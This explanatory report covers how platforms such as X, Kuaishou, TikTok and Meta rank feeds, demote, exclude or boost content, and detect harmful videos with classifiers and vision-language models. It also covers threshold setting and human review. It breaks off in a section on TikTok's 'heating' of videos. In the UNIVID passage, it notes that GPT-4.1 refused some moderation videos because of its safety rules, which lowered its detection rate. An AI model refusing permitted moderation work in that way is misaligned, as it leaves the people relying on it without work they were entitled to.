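# How platforms limit harmful content by boosting and suppression, and the fines they face over offensive livestreams

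## How recommendation feeds rank content and what boosting and suppression change

Social media platforms carry far more material than anyone could look at, so they use recommendation systems to choose and order the items on each user's screen, mostly by predicting what that user will do with them. They also use these systems to limit harm. A platform can delete a video that breaks its rules, or it can leave the video up but show it to fewer people or give its place in the feed to something else. All of these methods are harder to apply to livestreams, because people are already watching when the platform finds out what the broadcast contains. Governments now penalise platforms that find out too late. In February 2026, Chinese authorities fined the short-video platform Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan over offensive livestreams that had reached viewers the previous December.

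### From candidates to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually detailed example because it publishes code for its "For You" feed. According to X (2026), when a user requests a feed, the system looks for candidate posts in two places. One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other is everyone else's posts, which a model searches by turning the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picking the posts that best match the history. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A second model scores the remaining posts, and the system sorts them by score and keeps the top ones. A final check removes deleted posts, spam and gore.

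According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's reading of the code, the feed scores a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 and shows 35. It keeps 15 extra because the last check comes after the ranking and will remove some posts.

The score itself comes from a sum. For each post the model makes about sixty separate predictions: how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it or report it, how many seconds the user will spend on it, and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

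Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Useful or flattering actions have positive weights, while reports, blocks and mutes have negative ones. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004.

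In this example, a feed ranks three videos for a viewer who does not follow the accounts that posted them. One shows a street fight and stops just short of breaking the platform's ban on graphic violence, one is a cooking clip, and one is a first-aid lesson from a small account. The predictions below are hypothetical, but the weights are X's from August.

| Predicted action | Weight | Street fight | Cooking | First aid |
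|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% → 0.060 | 10% → 0.050 | 8% → 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 | 4% → 0.200 | 1% → 0.050 | 0.8% → 0.040 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 40 → 0.160 | 20 → 0.080 | 15 → 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.05% → −0.117 | 0.002% → −0.005 | 0.002% → −0.005 |
| **Score** | | **0.303** | **0.175** | **0.135** |

The street fight ranks first by a wide margin, even though the viewer is 25 times more likely to report it than to report the cooking clip. Her chance of reporting it would have to double, to about one in a thousand, for the fight to rank second.

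The weights multiply the predicted behaviour of one particular viewer, and the sum does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. After the release, people misread the weights by dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. The trade press wrote in similar terms, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gave replies a value of about 5 points "per action". On 14 August X's developers added a note to the code to explain how the weights work. They said a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. Even if thousands of people have reported the street fight, it can still come first for a viewer whom the model expects to enjoy it. Past reports may well influence the model's training or set off a separate review, but the formula does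 not subtract them.

Platforms also change the weights often. According to a tally by Mick, a user who follows each release (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72 some time after 24 November, so the August figures describe the weights only at that time.

After adding up a post's score, X multiplies it by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account that posted it. This leaves the three videos in the same order because she follows none of their accounts. X also lowers the scores of the second, third and fourth posts by the same author so that no single author fills the feed, and it spaces out similar posts.

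### Where each control acts

A platform that wants fewer people to see the street fight has several points at which it can step in.

Removal deletes an item so that nobody can open it. Suppression is any milder step that reduces how many people see an item while leaving it on the platform. Karami (2025), in *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation*, calls this "reduction" and includes friction on sharing. Within a feed, suppression mainly takes two forms. Exclusion from recommendation keeps the item out of recommended feeds, though followers or people with the link can still find it. Demotion lowers the item's ranking score, so it appears lower or less often. In boosting, the platform deliberately gives an item more reach than the ordinary ranking would.

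| Control | What happens to the score | New order for this viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the street fight | It has none | Cooking, first aid |
| Exclude the street fight from recommendation | Unchanged, but the system drops it from strangers' feeds | Cooking, first aid |
| Demote the street fight by half | 0.303 → 0.152 | Cooking, street fight, first aid |
| Boost first aid by half | 0.135 → 0.203 | Street fight, first aid, cooking |

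Removal and exclusion look the same to this viewer, but exclusion leaves the video in the feeds of people who follow the account that posted the fight, probably still at the top. An account with three million followers therefore loses much less from exclusion than an account with three hundred.

X's code implements this control through a separate set of visibility rules, which decide whether the system shows a post, covers it with a warning or drops it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only when the viewer does not follow the author. Antipov reports that posts labeled for spam, malicious links and some sexual material can stay visible to followers while disappearing from strangers' recommendations. The author still sees the post and hears from regular readers, but new viewers stop arriving. Karami rates downranking as hard for users to notice and removal as easy to notice,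 and much of the dispute over "shadow banning" stems from that difference.

A fixed penalty on a post's score does not produce a fixed cut in views. In the example, halving the fight's score moves it down one place. To get it below the first-aid lesson, the platform would have to multiply the score by less than about 0.45, and even that might leave it on top on a day when the other candidates scored lower. The same holds for boosts. An earlier version of Twitter's ranking code, released in 2023, multiplied paying users' scores by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* points out that this does not mean two to four times the reach.

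A post's score is negative if its predicted reports and mutes outweigh everything else. Halving a negative score raises it, for example from −0.2 to −0.1, so a penalty meant to suppress the post would boost it. X's code avoids this by moving all negative scores into a narrow band just above zero before applying any multiplier, which keeps those posts below every post whose score was originally positive.

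Boosting a harmless video may not reduce a viewer's exposure to a harmful one. Suppose the viewer watches only two videos. Without any intervention, she sees the street fight and the cooking clip. If the platform boosts the first-aid lesson by half, she sees the street fight and the lesson. The boost has displaced the harmless cooking clip, and her exposure to the fight has not changed. A bigger boost would not help, because even with the lesson at the top of the feed, the fight would be second. The platform has to demote the fight as well. Halving the fight's score while keeping the lesson's boost puts the fight third, behind the other two videos.

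The boosts in X's code have little to do with safety. One moves a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed if the post is less than a day old and fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. Another raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. The same methods would work equally well for health warnings. Deciding which control suits which kind of content is harder than explaining how each one works.

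### Content near the line

Platforms rely on suppression partly because much harmful content does not break their rules. Borderline content, like the fight video above, comes close to breaking a platform's rules without clearly doing so. The case for acting on it draws heavily on *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, an essay from November 2018 in which Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out how the company meant to respond to heavy criticism of what its feed spread. Left unchecked, he wrote, "people will engage disproportionately with more sensationalist and provocative content" (Zuckerberg, 2018).

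According to Packt Hub, which covered the essay, Facebook's research found that engagement rises as content gets close to the limit of what the company allows, even when people report not liking what they see. The pattern held wherever the company drew the line. Banning today's borderline material would therefore not fix the problem, because the posts just inside the new limit would then draw the most attention.

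A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement gives the widest reach to material just short of a violation, because that material scores highest. People who post for reach then learn to produce more of it. Facebook called this an incentive problem and responded by demoting content progressively as it approached the limit of what its rules allowed. Distribution would then fall where engagement naturally rose, and creators would lose viewers as they moved closer to the limit.

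Facebook made this finding about its own users, and it had an interest in a remedy that kept posts up while answering its critics. But the finding fits how engagement ranking works, and it explains why negative weights are a poor substitute for a policy on borderline content. The weights reflect what each viewer is likely to reject, so the formula will keep showing fight videos to someone who enjoys them and does not report them. To act on the content itself, a platform needs a way to recognise it.

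### How a platform recognises what to act on

Platforms rely on classifiers, which are models that score how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as sexual content. The platform sets a threshold, the score at which it acts. The classifier can score an item wrongly, and the threshold can be set too high or too low.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 new videos, of which 100 break the rules. The prevalence of violations, or their share of all videos, is 1%. The platform runs its classifier on every video and flags those that score above 0.8. It flags 120 videos, and human reviewers confirm that 80 of them are violations. Precision is the share of flagged videos that break the rules, which is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking videos that the system flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The system has flagged 40 harmless videos and missed 20 harmful ones.

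Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the system flag 400 videos and catch 95 of the violations. Recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 24%, so about three in four flagged videos broke no rules.

Precision also depends on prevalence, and when violations are rare, most flags are false alarms. If the classifier, back at its first threshold, screens another 10,000 videos with only 10 violations, it still catches 8 and still wrongly flags about 40. Its precision falls to 17%, although it is as good as before.

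Platforms can also measure prevalence by views, which may give a quite different figure. If the 100 violations in the first batch drew 30,000 of its million views, they made up 1% of the videos but 3% of the views. The view-based figure tracks harm more closely, and it is the one that suppression can lower without deleting anything.

These trade-offs explain the two sets of rules on X. One of its spam labels includes the words "high recall", meaning that X has tuned the classifier to catch as much spam as possible and accepts more false positives as a result. A false positive matters little when it keeps a stranger's post out of a recommended feed with thousands of others to show. For a follower, the same mistake would hide a post that person had asked to receive, so X does not apply the label there.

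The ranking described above depends on having a finished item to score. Before first recommending a recorded video, a platform can hold it back, run the classifier twice or send a doubtful case to a person. A livestream cannot be checked beforehand, a score from the first minute is a poor guide to the thirtieth, and people are watching while the system decides. If 5,000 people are watching and the platform takes six minutes to act, they accumulate 30,000 viewer-minutes of exposure. Suppression is also much less effective, because excluding the stream from recommendation stops new people from arriving but leaves the 5,000 already there watching until somebody ends the broadcast.

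## Detecting harmful videos and setting the threshold for action

Kuaishou, which Chinese authorities fined over its livestreams, has published a detailed account of how it moderates recorded videos. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KuaiMod, a model that judges hundreds of thousands of uploads a day.

### Learning from viewers' reactions

Kuaishou finds examples of harmful video by tracking how viewers react. Each day it sorts new uploads into queues.

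| Queue | What puts a video there |
|---|---|
| High report | It is among the day's most reported videos and has more than 30 reports |
| High dislike | It has one of the day's highest dislike rates, above 50% |
| Negative comments | It has more than 2,000 plays, and over 80% of its comments are negative |
| High quality | Reviewers rated it highly, nobody reported it and under 0.1% of viewers disliked it |

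A queued video may not break any rules, because people also dislike videos that are merely dull. Experienced annotators therefore watch the queued videos and decide which rule, if any, each one breaks. For the first round of training, Kuaishou sampled 50,000 videos from these queues over six months.

KuaiMod itself is a vision-language model, which means that it processes pictures and text together. It has 7 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and Kuaishou chose that modest size to keep running costs down. For each video the model receives sampled frames, the title, any on-screen text, a transcript of the speech and users' comments. It then writes out its reasoning in five stages:

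1. It describes the frames in words, so that all the evidence is text.
2. It goes through the description, title, on-screen text and transcript in turn, looking for explicit violations.
3. It checks whether this evidence already supports a verdict.
4. If the case is still unclear, it uses the comments to assess how the video affected viewers.
5. It summarises the findings and assigns a label, with the main reasons.

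The original labels covered 15 kinds of violation, plus one for acceptable videos, and Kuaishou has since expanded the list to more than 100. The drawback of the fourth stage is that it uses comments, so people must watch a doubtful video and comment on it before all the evidence is available to the model.

Human annotators supply only verdicts, so Kuaishou used a larger model, with 20 billion parameters, to write the five-stage arguments. Given a video and its verdict, this model explained why the verdict was right, then rewrote the explanation in the order of the five stages so that it ran from the evidence to the label. People corrected the faulty arguments. Kuaishou trained KuaiMod first on the good examples and then on pairs of right and wrong answers about the same video.

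When Lu and colleagues trained the model without the staging, recall on their test fell from 84.6% to 73.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model with no moderation training got 52.7% of verdicts right, less than the 57.8% that a rule that approved every video would have scored on the same test.

### Retraining on disagreements

New kinds of harmful video appear faster than a company can rewrite its rules. Lu and colleagues compare KuaiMod to common law, in which judges rely on earlier cases, because Kuaishou updates the model daily by adding cases.

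The update starts with a crude assumption that videos in the report, dislike and comment queues break the rules and that the high-quality ones do not. Kuaishou adds a queue of the day's most popular videos, which it also assumes are acceptable. The current model then classifies all the videos, and annotators review only those where its classification contradicts the assumption. If the model was wrong, its answer and the corrected one form a training pair. If the model was right and viewers just disliked the video, the larger model writes an explanation of what might have bothered them and why the video breaks no rule. A few hundred such cases are enough for a day's training.

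This method is cheap, but it cannot find a violation that viewers enjoy and the model passes. Suppose the street fight in the earlier example did break the ban on graphic violence. If one viewer in 2,000 reports it, it needs about 60,000 views to collect 30 reports. If it becomes popular before then, Kuaishou assumes it is acceptable, the model also classifies it as acceptable, and no annotator sees it. To find such videos, a platform has to have annotators review a random sample of all videos, including those nobody has reported.

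### Screening everything at a bearable cost

KuaiMod judges 6.81 videos a second on 48 RTX 4090 graphics cards, or about 590,000 a day. Lu and colleagues put the actual load at about 600,000 candidate videos a day, so the cluster has no spare capacity and any evening rush of uploads would create a backlog.

TikTok has far more videos to check. According to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026), the company removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded. That implies roughly 400 million uploads a day. Checking them all at KuaiMod's speed would take more than 32,000 cards.

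TikTok's answer is a cascade, in which a cheap model looks at everything and passes only the risky videos to a costly one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, built theirs in two stages:

- **The router** turns each new video into a list of numbers and compares it with a bank of known harmful videos. Videos that resemble none of them go no further. When a new kind of violation appears, staff can add examples to the bank without retraining anything.
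- **The ranker** is a large multimodal model. It receives what the router lets through, together with a question about the video, and its answer is a single word, yes or no. The system converts the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" into a score, which TikTok can compare with a threshold.

In an A/B test on 12 kinds of violation, the router kept 97.5% of videos from reaching the large model. TikTok automatically acted on 41% more videos on average, and precision improved by 19%, so the extra actions were not simply extra mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that the system needs 1.5% of the computing required to run the large model on every video. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% of videos that still reach the large model, but even 2.5% would be about a fortyfold reduction.

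The cascade cannot recover violations that the router drops. If the router passes 90% of violations and the ranker catches 85% of those, the system catches about 77%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not say how large it is.

### What happens when violations are rare

A cascade also improves precision, and KuaiMod's test results show why a platform needs that. The benchmark has 1,000 videos, 422 harmful and 578 fine. KuaiMod flagged 357 of the harmful videos, a recall of 84.6%, and 11 of the fine ones, so its precision was 357 out of 368, or 97%.

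Hardly any platform has a feed in which 42% of videos are harmful. The table assumes that KuaiMod still flags 84.6% of harmful videos and 1.9% of harmless ones, and varies only the share of videos that are harmful.

| Harmful videos per 100,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,200 (as in the benchmark) | 35,701 | 1,098 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 8,460 | 1,710 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 846 | 1,881 | 31% |
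| 500 | 423 | 1,891 | 18% |

If one video in 100 is harmful, more than two flags in three are false alarms. TikTok's removals suggest that the true rate is about 1% or lower, but they leave out the violations TikTok missed and include 8.8 million videos that it later reinstated.

The 31% precision figure is uncertain because it rests on only 11 wrong flags. With so few errors, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.4%, which would put precision between about 46% and 20%. The benchmark was also easier than a real feed. Lu and colleagues kept only videos on which the annotators agreed, and they drew the acceptable ones from a queue of unreported videos, so the benchmark probably contains few of the borderline videos that cause the most trouble.

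To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 1% without losing recall, KuaiMod would have to flag fewer than one harmless video in 1,000, about a twentieth of its measured rate. A benchmark with 578 harmless videos is too small to test for that, because a model with such a low rate would usually make one mistake on it or none.

A platform can instead raise the prevalence of harmful videos among those the model checks. In one of its trials, which cut user reports by about a fifth, Kuaishou ran KuaiMod only on videos that users had already reported more than five times. The cascade raises prevalence without waiting for reports. Suppose a router passes 2,500 of 100,000 videos, including 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Then 36% of that group is harmful, and a ranker with KuaiMod's error rates would make 761 correct flags and about 30 wrong ones. Real results will be worse, because the acceptable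 videos that get past a router are the ones that look like violations. TikTok's ranker, tested on videos that had passed its router, reached a best F1 score (an average that is high only when precision and recall are both high) of 61%.

Companies report high precision for the removals they make. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten is a mistake, and these mistakes amount to less than one in 1,000 of all posts. Both numbers can look good while a system misses a lot of harmful content, because a platform can raise its precision by acting only on the clearest cases.

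### Where to set the threshold

A threshold trades wrongful actions against missed violations, and the best place for it depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a video breaks the rules. Let *H* be the harm that an action prevents if the video does break them, and *W* the harm the action does if the video is innocent. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which gives

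Threshold = W / (W + H)

Severe harm makes *H* large and lowers the threshold. An action that is hard to undo makes *W* large and raises it.

A platform can often take several steps, each harsher than the last, and each needs its own threshold. The costs in this table are invented, and each row counts only what that step adds to the previous one.

| Video | Step | W | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
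| Street fight | Exclude from recommendation | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Street fight | Then remove | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Filmed killing | Exclude from recommendation | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Filmed killing | Then remove | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| Filmed killing | Then ban the account for good | 190 | 10 | 95% |

If a platform wrongly excludes a video from recommendation, it can lift the exclusion within minutes, and the poster will have lost some views. It therefore makes sense to exclude a video that has a 2% chance of showing a killing, even though 49 out of 50 exclusions at exactly that threshold would be mistaken. A permanent ban takes away an innocent person's audience and perhaps their income, so it needs near certainty even when the suspected offence is grave. A single threshold for "violence" would be wrong in at least four of these five rows.

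A missed violation does more damage in a video that a million people will see than in one that 50 will see, so *H* grows with expected views and the threshold should fall. A platform can apply this by rescoring a video against a stricter standard before the feed spreads it widely.

The formula needs a true probability, but a classifier's raw score usually isn't one. Suppose a model was trained on a collection in which one video in five broke the rules, about the share in KuaiMod's training data, and it gives a new video a score of 0.8. In that collection, the score means odds of 4 to 1 that the video breaks the rules. The starting odds were 1 to 4, so the evidence in the video multiplied them by 16. On a platform where one video in 100 breaks the rules, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 16 gives 16 to 99, a probability of 14%. If the platform removed every video scoring around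 0.8, about six in seven removals would be mistakes.

To calibrate the scores, staff take a sample of live videos that scored around 0.8, judge them by hand, and use the share that break the rules as the probability that a video with that score breaks them. They have to do this separately for each rule, and again whenever the model or the mix of uploads changes.

### When a person should decide

Human review takes money and time, so a platform should use it where the expected cost of the model's mistakes is higher than the cost of the review. If a review costs 2 in the table's units and the reviewer gets the answer right, review is worthwhile for removing a suspected killing when *p* is between about 10% and 78%. Below that range the platform can leave the video up, and above it the platform can remove the video automatically. Review is never worthwhile for excluding the street fight from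 recommendation, because the expected cost of an automatic decision there is always less than 1. For the permanent ban, review is worthwhile when *p* is between 20% and 99%. While a case waits for a reviewer, the platform can keep the video out of recommended feeds.

Meta roughly follows this logic in dividing work between people and AI. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on informing the police, while AI does a growing share of the rest.

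The price of human review has limited how much of it platforms buy. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with AI models on 1,500 videos for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. The reviewers reached 98% precision and 97% recall at a cost of $974, or about 65 cents a video. The most accurate AI models, all from Google's Gemini family, cost between $28 and $56 for the whole set. Gemini 2.0 Flash raised more false alarms (98% recall, 84% precision), while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cost $419, missed more unsuitable videos (83% recall, 94% precision). Those models are now old, but the reviewers' price is still useful. At 65 cents each, the 2,727 flags that KuaiMod would raise per 100,000 videos at 1% prevalence would cost about $1,770 to check, and a better model would save 65 cents for each false alarm it avoided.

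Platforms have automated many of their moderation decisions. In the first half of 2026, automated systems made 94.1% of TikTok's 104 million removals in the EU without human review, according to company figures in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Social Media Today reports that TikTok said 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. TikTok made 112 million removals in that period, 93.8% of them automatically, so an error rate of 2.4% implies about 2.5 million wrong decisions.

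People are also needed to check the automated system as a whole, because a model repeats the same mistake on every similar video. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the company's false positives. By June 2026 AI had replaced half of Meta's human reviews, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), and the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions, was worried about systematic errors across millions of posts. Human judgement can also shift. Meta's measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, and the company attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

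### What the models of 2026 change

*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that replaces more than 1,000 separate classifiers with one vision-language model. The model writes a short description of each video that points out possible violations. Smaller models then use the description to decide whether the video breaks the rules, and staff can read it to see why. The system costs about $180 per million videos to run, compared with more than $3,000 for two commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. It nearly matched Gemini at describing violations, catching 54% of the relevant events to Gemini's 55%. GPT-4.1 caught 36%, partly because its safety rules made it refuse some videos.

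In simulations on ByteDance's traffic, the new system cut the share of views going to missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146%. It also cut the rate of wrongly flagged videos from 35.4% to 22.3%. Better models can reduce both mistakes at once, which moving a threshold can't do. But the trade-off between catching violations and flagging accurately returned when Yang and colleagues let the decision model consult a library of about 100,000 past violations. The model caught 53.6% of the violations that had previously slipped through, up from 51.1%, but its precision dropped from 85.4% to 78.3%.

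Other gains come from analysing sound directly, since most systems convert speech to a transcript, which loses tone of voice, screams and background noise. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, trained a TikTok model on the sound itself and tested it on videos and livestreams from more than 100 regions. Their score averages precision over all levels of recall, so random guessing would score the share of violations in the test set. For sexual content, where 12% of the test set were violations, the score rose from 0.447 with transcripts to 0.554 with sound. For violence, where 8% were violations, it rose only from 0.559 to 0.580, which is within the margin of error. These scores are far above chance but still far from reliable. Ye and colleagues also found that a version trained to transcribe speech more accurately was worse at moderation.

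Small specialised models are also better at detecting content that users deliberately disguise. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2-billion-parameter model from Hello Group, a Chinese social networking company, found 82.8% of rule-breaking text that users had distorted or hidden in images, against 76.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no special training. The smaller model averaged 94% recall on seven ordinary moderation tasks, though recall does not measure how many innocent images a model flags.

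Meta's results suggest that gains vary widely by type of content. Its new AI systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Overall, the improvement was smaller. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites internal tests in which language models made 13% fewer errors on average and found 10% more violations. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. The prevalence of violent content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over the same period because of events in the news.

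Detection models still have weaknesses. UNIVID can miss a violation that appears in a single frame because it samples frames instead of processing the whole video. In Ye and colleagues' tests, their model's error rate in transcribing Arabic was 45.5%, against 6.5% for English. A threshold calibrated on English videos could therefore be badly wrong for Arabic ones, and a platform would not notice unless it measured precision and recall in each language.

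## Choosing between removal, reduced reach and added reach

Removal suits flagged videos that nobody should be able to find, such as a filmed killing, because even views from followers who go looking for them add to the harm. It also makes clear to the person who posted the video that the platform does not allow such material. But a mistaken removal does more damage than a mistaken change in reach, and removal does not fit borderline content.

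Excluding a video from recommendations rests on the narrower claim that a platform does not owe people an audience of strangers, even if it may owe them a place to post. An excluded video stays out of strangers' recommended feeds even when the platform has little else to show.

A platform that excludes a lot of videos may run short of things to recommend. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, worked on this problem with Kuaishou data. Their method drops every candidate that scores below a cut-off, and it picks the cut-off using a sample of users whose reactions are already known. If *n* is the number of users in the sample, *R* the average share of flagged videos in their recommendations and α the highest share the platform will accept, the method takes the lowest cut-off at which

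*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 users and a limit of 2%, the measured average must be about 1.9% or less. The limit then holds on average for future users who resemble the sample, though any one of them may see more. The system refills the feed with videos the user has already watched without complaint.

User flags are a weak guide to which videos are harmful, because they are rare and people also flag videos they merely dislike. De Toni and colleagues studied 7,601 Kuaishou users who had flagged at least one video during a month in 2022. Over 95% of them flagged fewer than one video in 100, and about 8% were later shown a video they had already flagged.

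Demotion suits doubtful cases because the platform can demote content further as it becomes more confident that the content is harmful. The next example shows why demotion is the hardest step to predict.

Hiding an item behind a click suits disturbing but legitimate material, such as war footage. It protects people who would otherwise see the item by accident and lets everyone else choose whether to view it. Platforms can combine it with other steps. Karami's example is Reddit's "quarantine", which puts a whole community behind a warning page and keeps it out of search results and recommendations.

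Holding an item until somebody has reviewed it prevents all exposure before the review, which makes it attractive for the most serious suspected violations. As a general policy, it would take a lot of reviewer time. At KuaiMod's error rates, if one video in 100 breaks the rules, a reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need 45 hours for every 100,000 videos, and most of the flagged videos would be harmless. A delay of several hours can also make a news clip useless.

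### Why the same demotion can bury a video or barely move it

In an invented example, a video scores 0.90 for each of two viewers, whose feeds show up to 35 posts each. The platform halves the score to 0.45.

| | Busy feed | Thin feed |
|---|---|---|
| Competing posts | 200, spaced evenly from 0.80 down to 0.40 | 5, scoring 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 |
| Place before the demotion | 1st | 1st |
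| Place after the demotion | 176th | 2nd |
| Multiplier that would keep the video off the screen | Anything below about 0.81 | None |

In the busy feed, halving the video's score has the same effect as excluding it, and so would a cut of only 20%. In the thin feed, halving the score moves the video down one place, and the viewer will probably still see it. Even a multiplier of 0.1 would only make it the last of six posts.

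Thin feeds are common among new users and among people who read a language with few posts. A feed can also be thin because someone watches little except street fights. The model may then score every fight near 0.90 and everything else below 0.40, so halving the fights' scores leaves them at the top in the same order. The multiplier therefore has the least effect on the viewers who most want to see the material, and they are likely to be the ones the platform worries about most.

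Score reductions also compound. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X multiplies the score of an author's second post in a feed by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and the fourth by about 0.34, with a floor of 0.25. If X also halved the second post's score for safety reasons, the post would keep about 31% of its original score.

A platform that wants a predictable cut in reach can set the cut directly instead of lowering an item's score, for example by withholding the item from half of the viewers who would otherwise have seen it. X's code contains a similar mechanism, which assigns each pairing of a post and a viewer to one of 100 permanent groups and can withhold posts from a chosen number of those groups. X built it for experiments and has set the number of withheld groups to zero.

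### What the platforms suppress

In January 2019, YouTube said in a post called *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were a fake miracle cure for a serious illness, the claim that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about events such as the September 11 attacks. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos. The affected videos would stay on the site, and subscribers could still find them in their recommendations and in search.

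TikTok has two separate labels, according to the company rules quoted in ConductAtlas' *TikTok Community Guidelines*. Only adults can view "Age-Restricted" content, while "FYF Ineligible" content stays on the app but out of the For You feed. Tubefilter's *TikTok is cleaning up the For You Page* (2024) reports that the subjects barred from the feed under that year's new eligibility standards included dieting, extreme fitness, sexual suggestiveness, overgeneralised mental health information and sadness, which covered sharing sad quotes. A rule that broad will also keep out posts by people describing their own depression.

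In a filing published by California's attorney general, TikTok also states that nothing posted by a user under 16 is eligible for the For You feed. This exclusion applies regardless of what the video shows. It is one of the company's protections for younger users, and it keeps strangers from coming across a child's videos in the feed.

X limits the reach of posts that break its rules. Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*, a 2023 update on enforcement, described this as one of the measures the company already used. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, the company may remove a restricted post from search, trends, recommended notifications and both the For You and Following timelines, turn off likes and replies, and keep advertisements away from it. Under the strictest restriction, people can find the post only on its author's profile. This goes well beyond exclusion from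 recommendation, because followers no longer see the post in their feeds either.

X also puts some adult content and graphic violence behind a warning even when the post breaks no rule. According to X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited*, the company may limit posts that it judges "low quality" or that fall within one of its experiments, even if the author has done nothing wrong.

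Meta has moved furthest from its earlier position. In 2018 Zuckerberg proposed reducing the reach of posts more the closer they came to breaking the rules, to discourage creators from approaching that line. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* state that the company removed its guideline on borderline content in October 2023 because it had switched to personalised ranking for such material. Under the current policy, *Types of Content We Demote*, Facebook may show sexually suggestive photographs, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images less often to people who prefer not to see them.

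That change undoes most of the 2018 argument. If a gory video is hidden only from people who dislike such videos, its creator loses only viewers who wouldn't have watched anyway, and is still rewarded for coming close to breaking the rules.

The larger cutback came in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company was demoting "too much content that our systems predict might violate our standards" and would drop most of those demotions and require greater confidence for the rest. According to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, the company had already begun to let suspected hoaxes spread more widely while they waited for a fact-check. Iyer (2025), in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, judged the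 accompanying changes to Meta's algorithm the least clear part of the announcement and probably the most important.

In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen more demotion guidelines, including those on sensationalist health posts, posts showing suspicious virality, content from repeat rule-breakers and unsafe reporting about suicide. Meta explained only one removal in its change log, saying that it now uses personalised ranking to handle comments people are likely to report or hide. It is unclear from the log whether Meta stopped the other thirteen demotions or only stopped listing them.

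Meta still reduces the reach of content that its systems flag as probably breaking the rules, and it adjusts the penalty based on the system's confidence and the poster's record. It may also temporarily change its enforcement in one region or during a crisis.

### Adding reach

In January 2023 *Forbes* reported that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could choose videos to "heat", which meant pushing them into For You feeds until they reached a set number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for 1–2% of all daily views. The magazine's sources said that staff had used heating to court influencers and brands, and that some had heated their own accounts or a spouse's. TikTok replied that only a few people in the United States could approve videos for promotion there, and that such videos made up about 0.002% of those in For You feeds.

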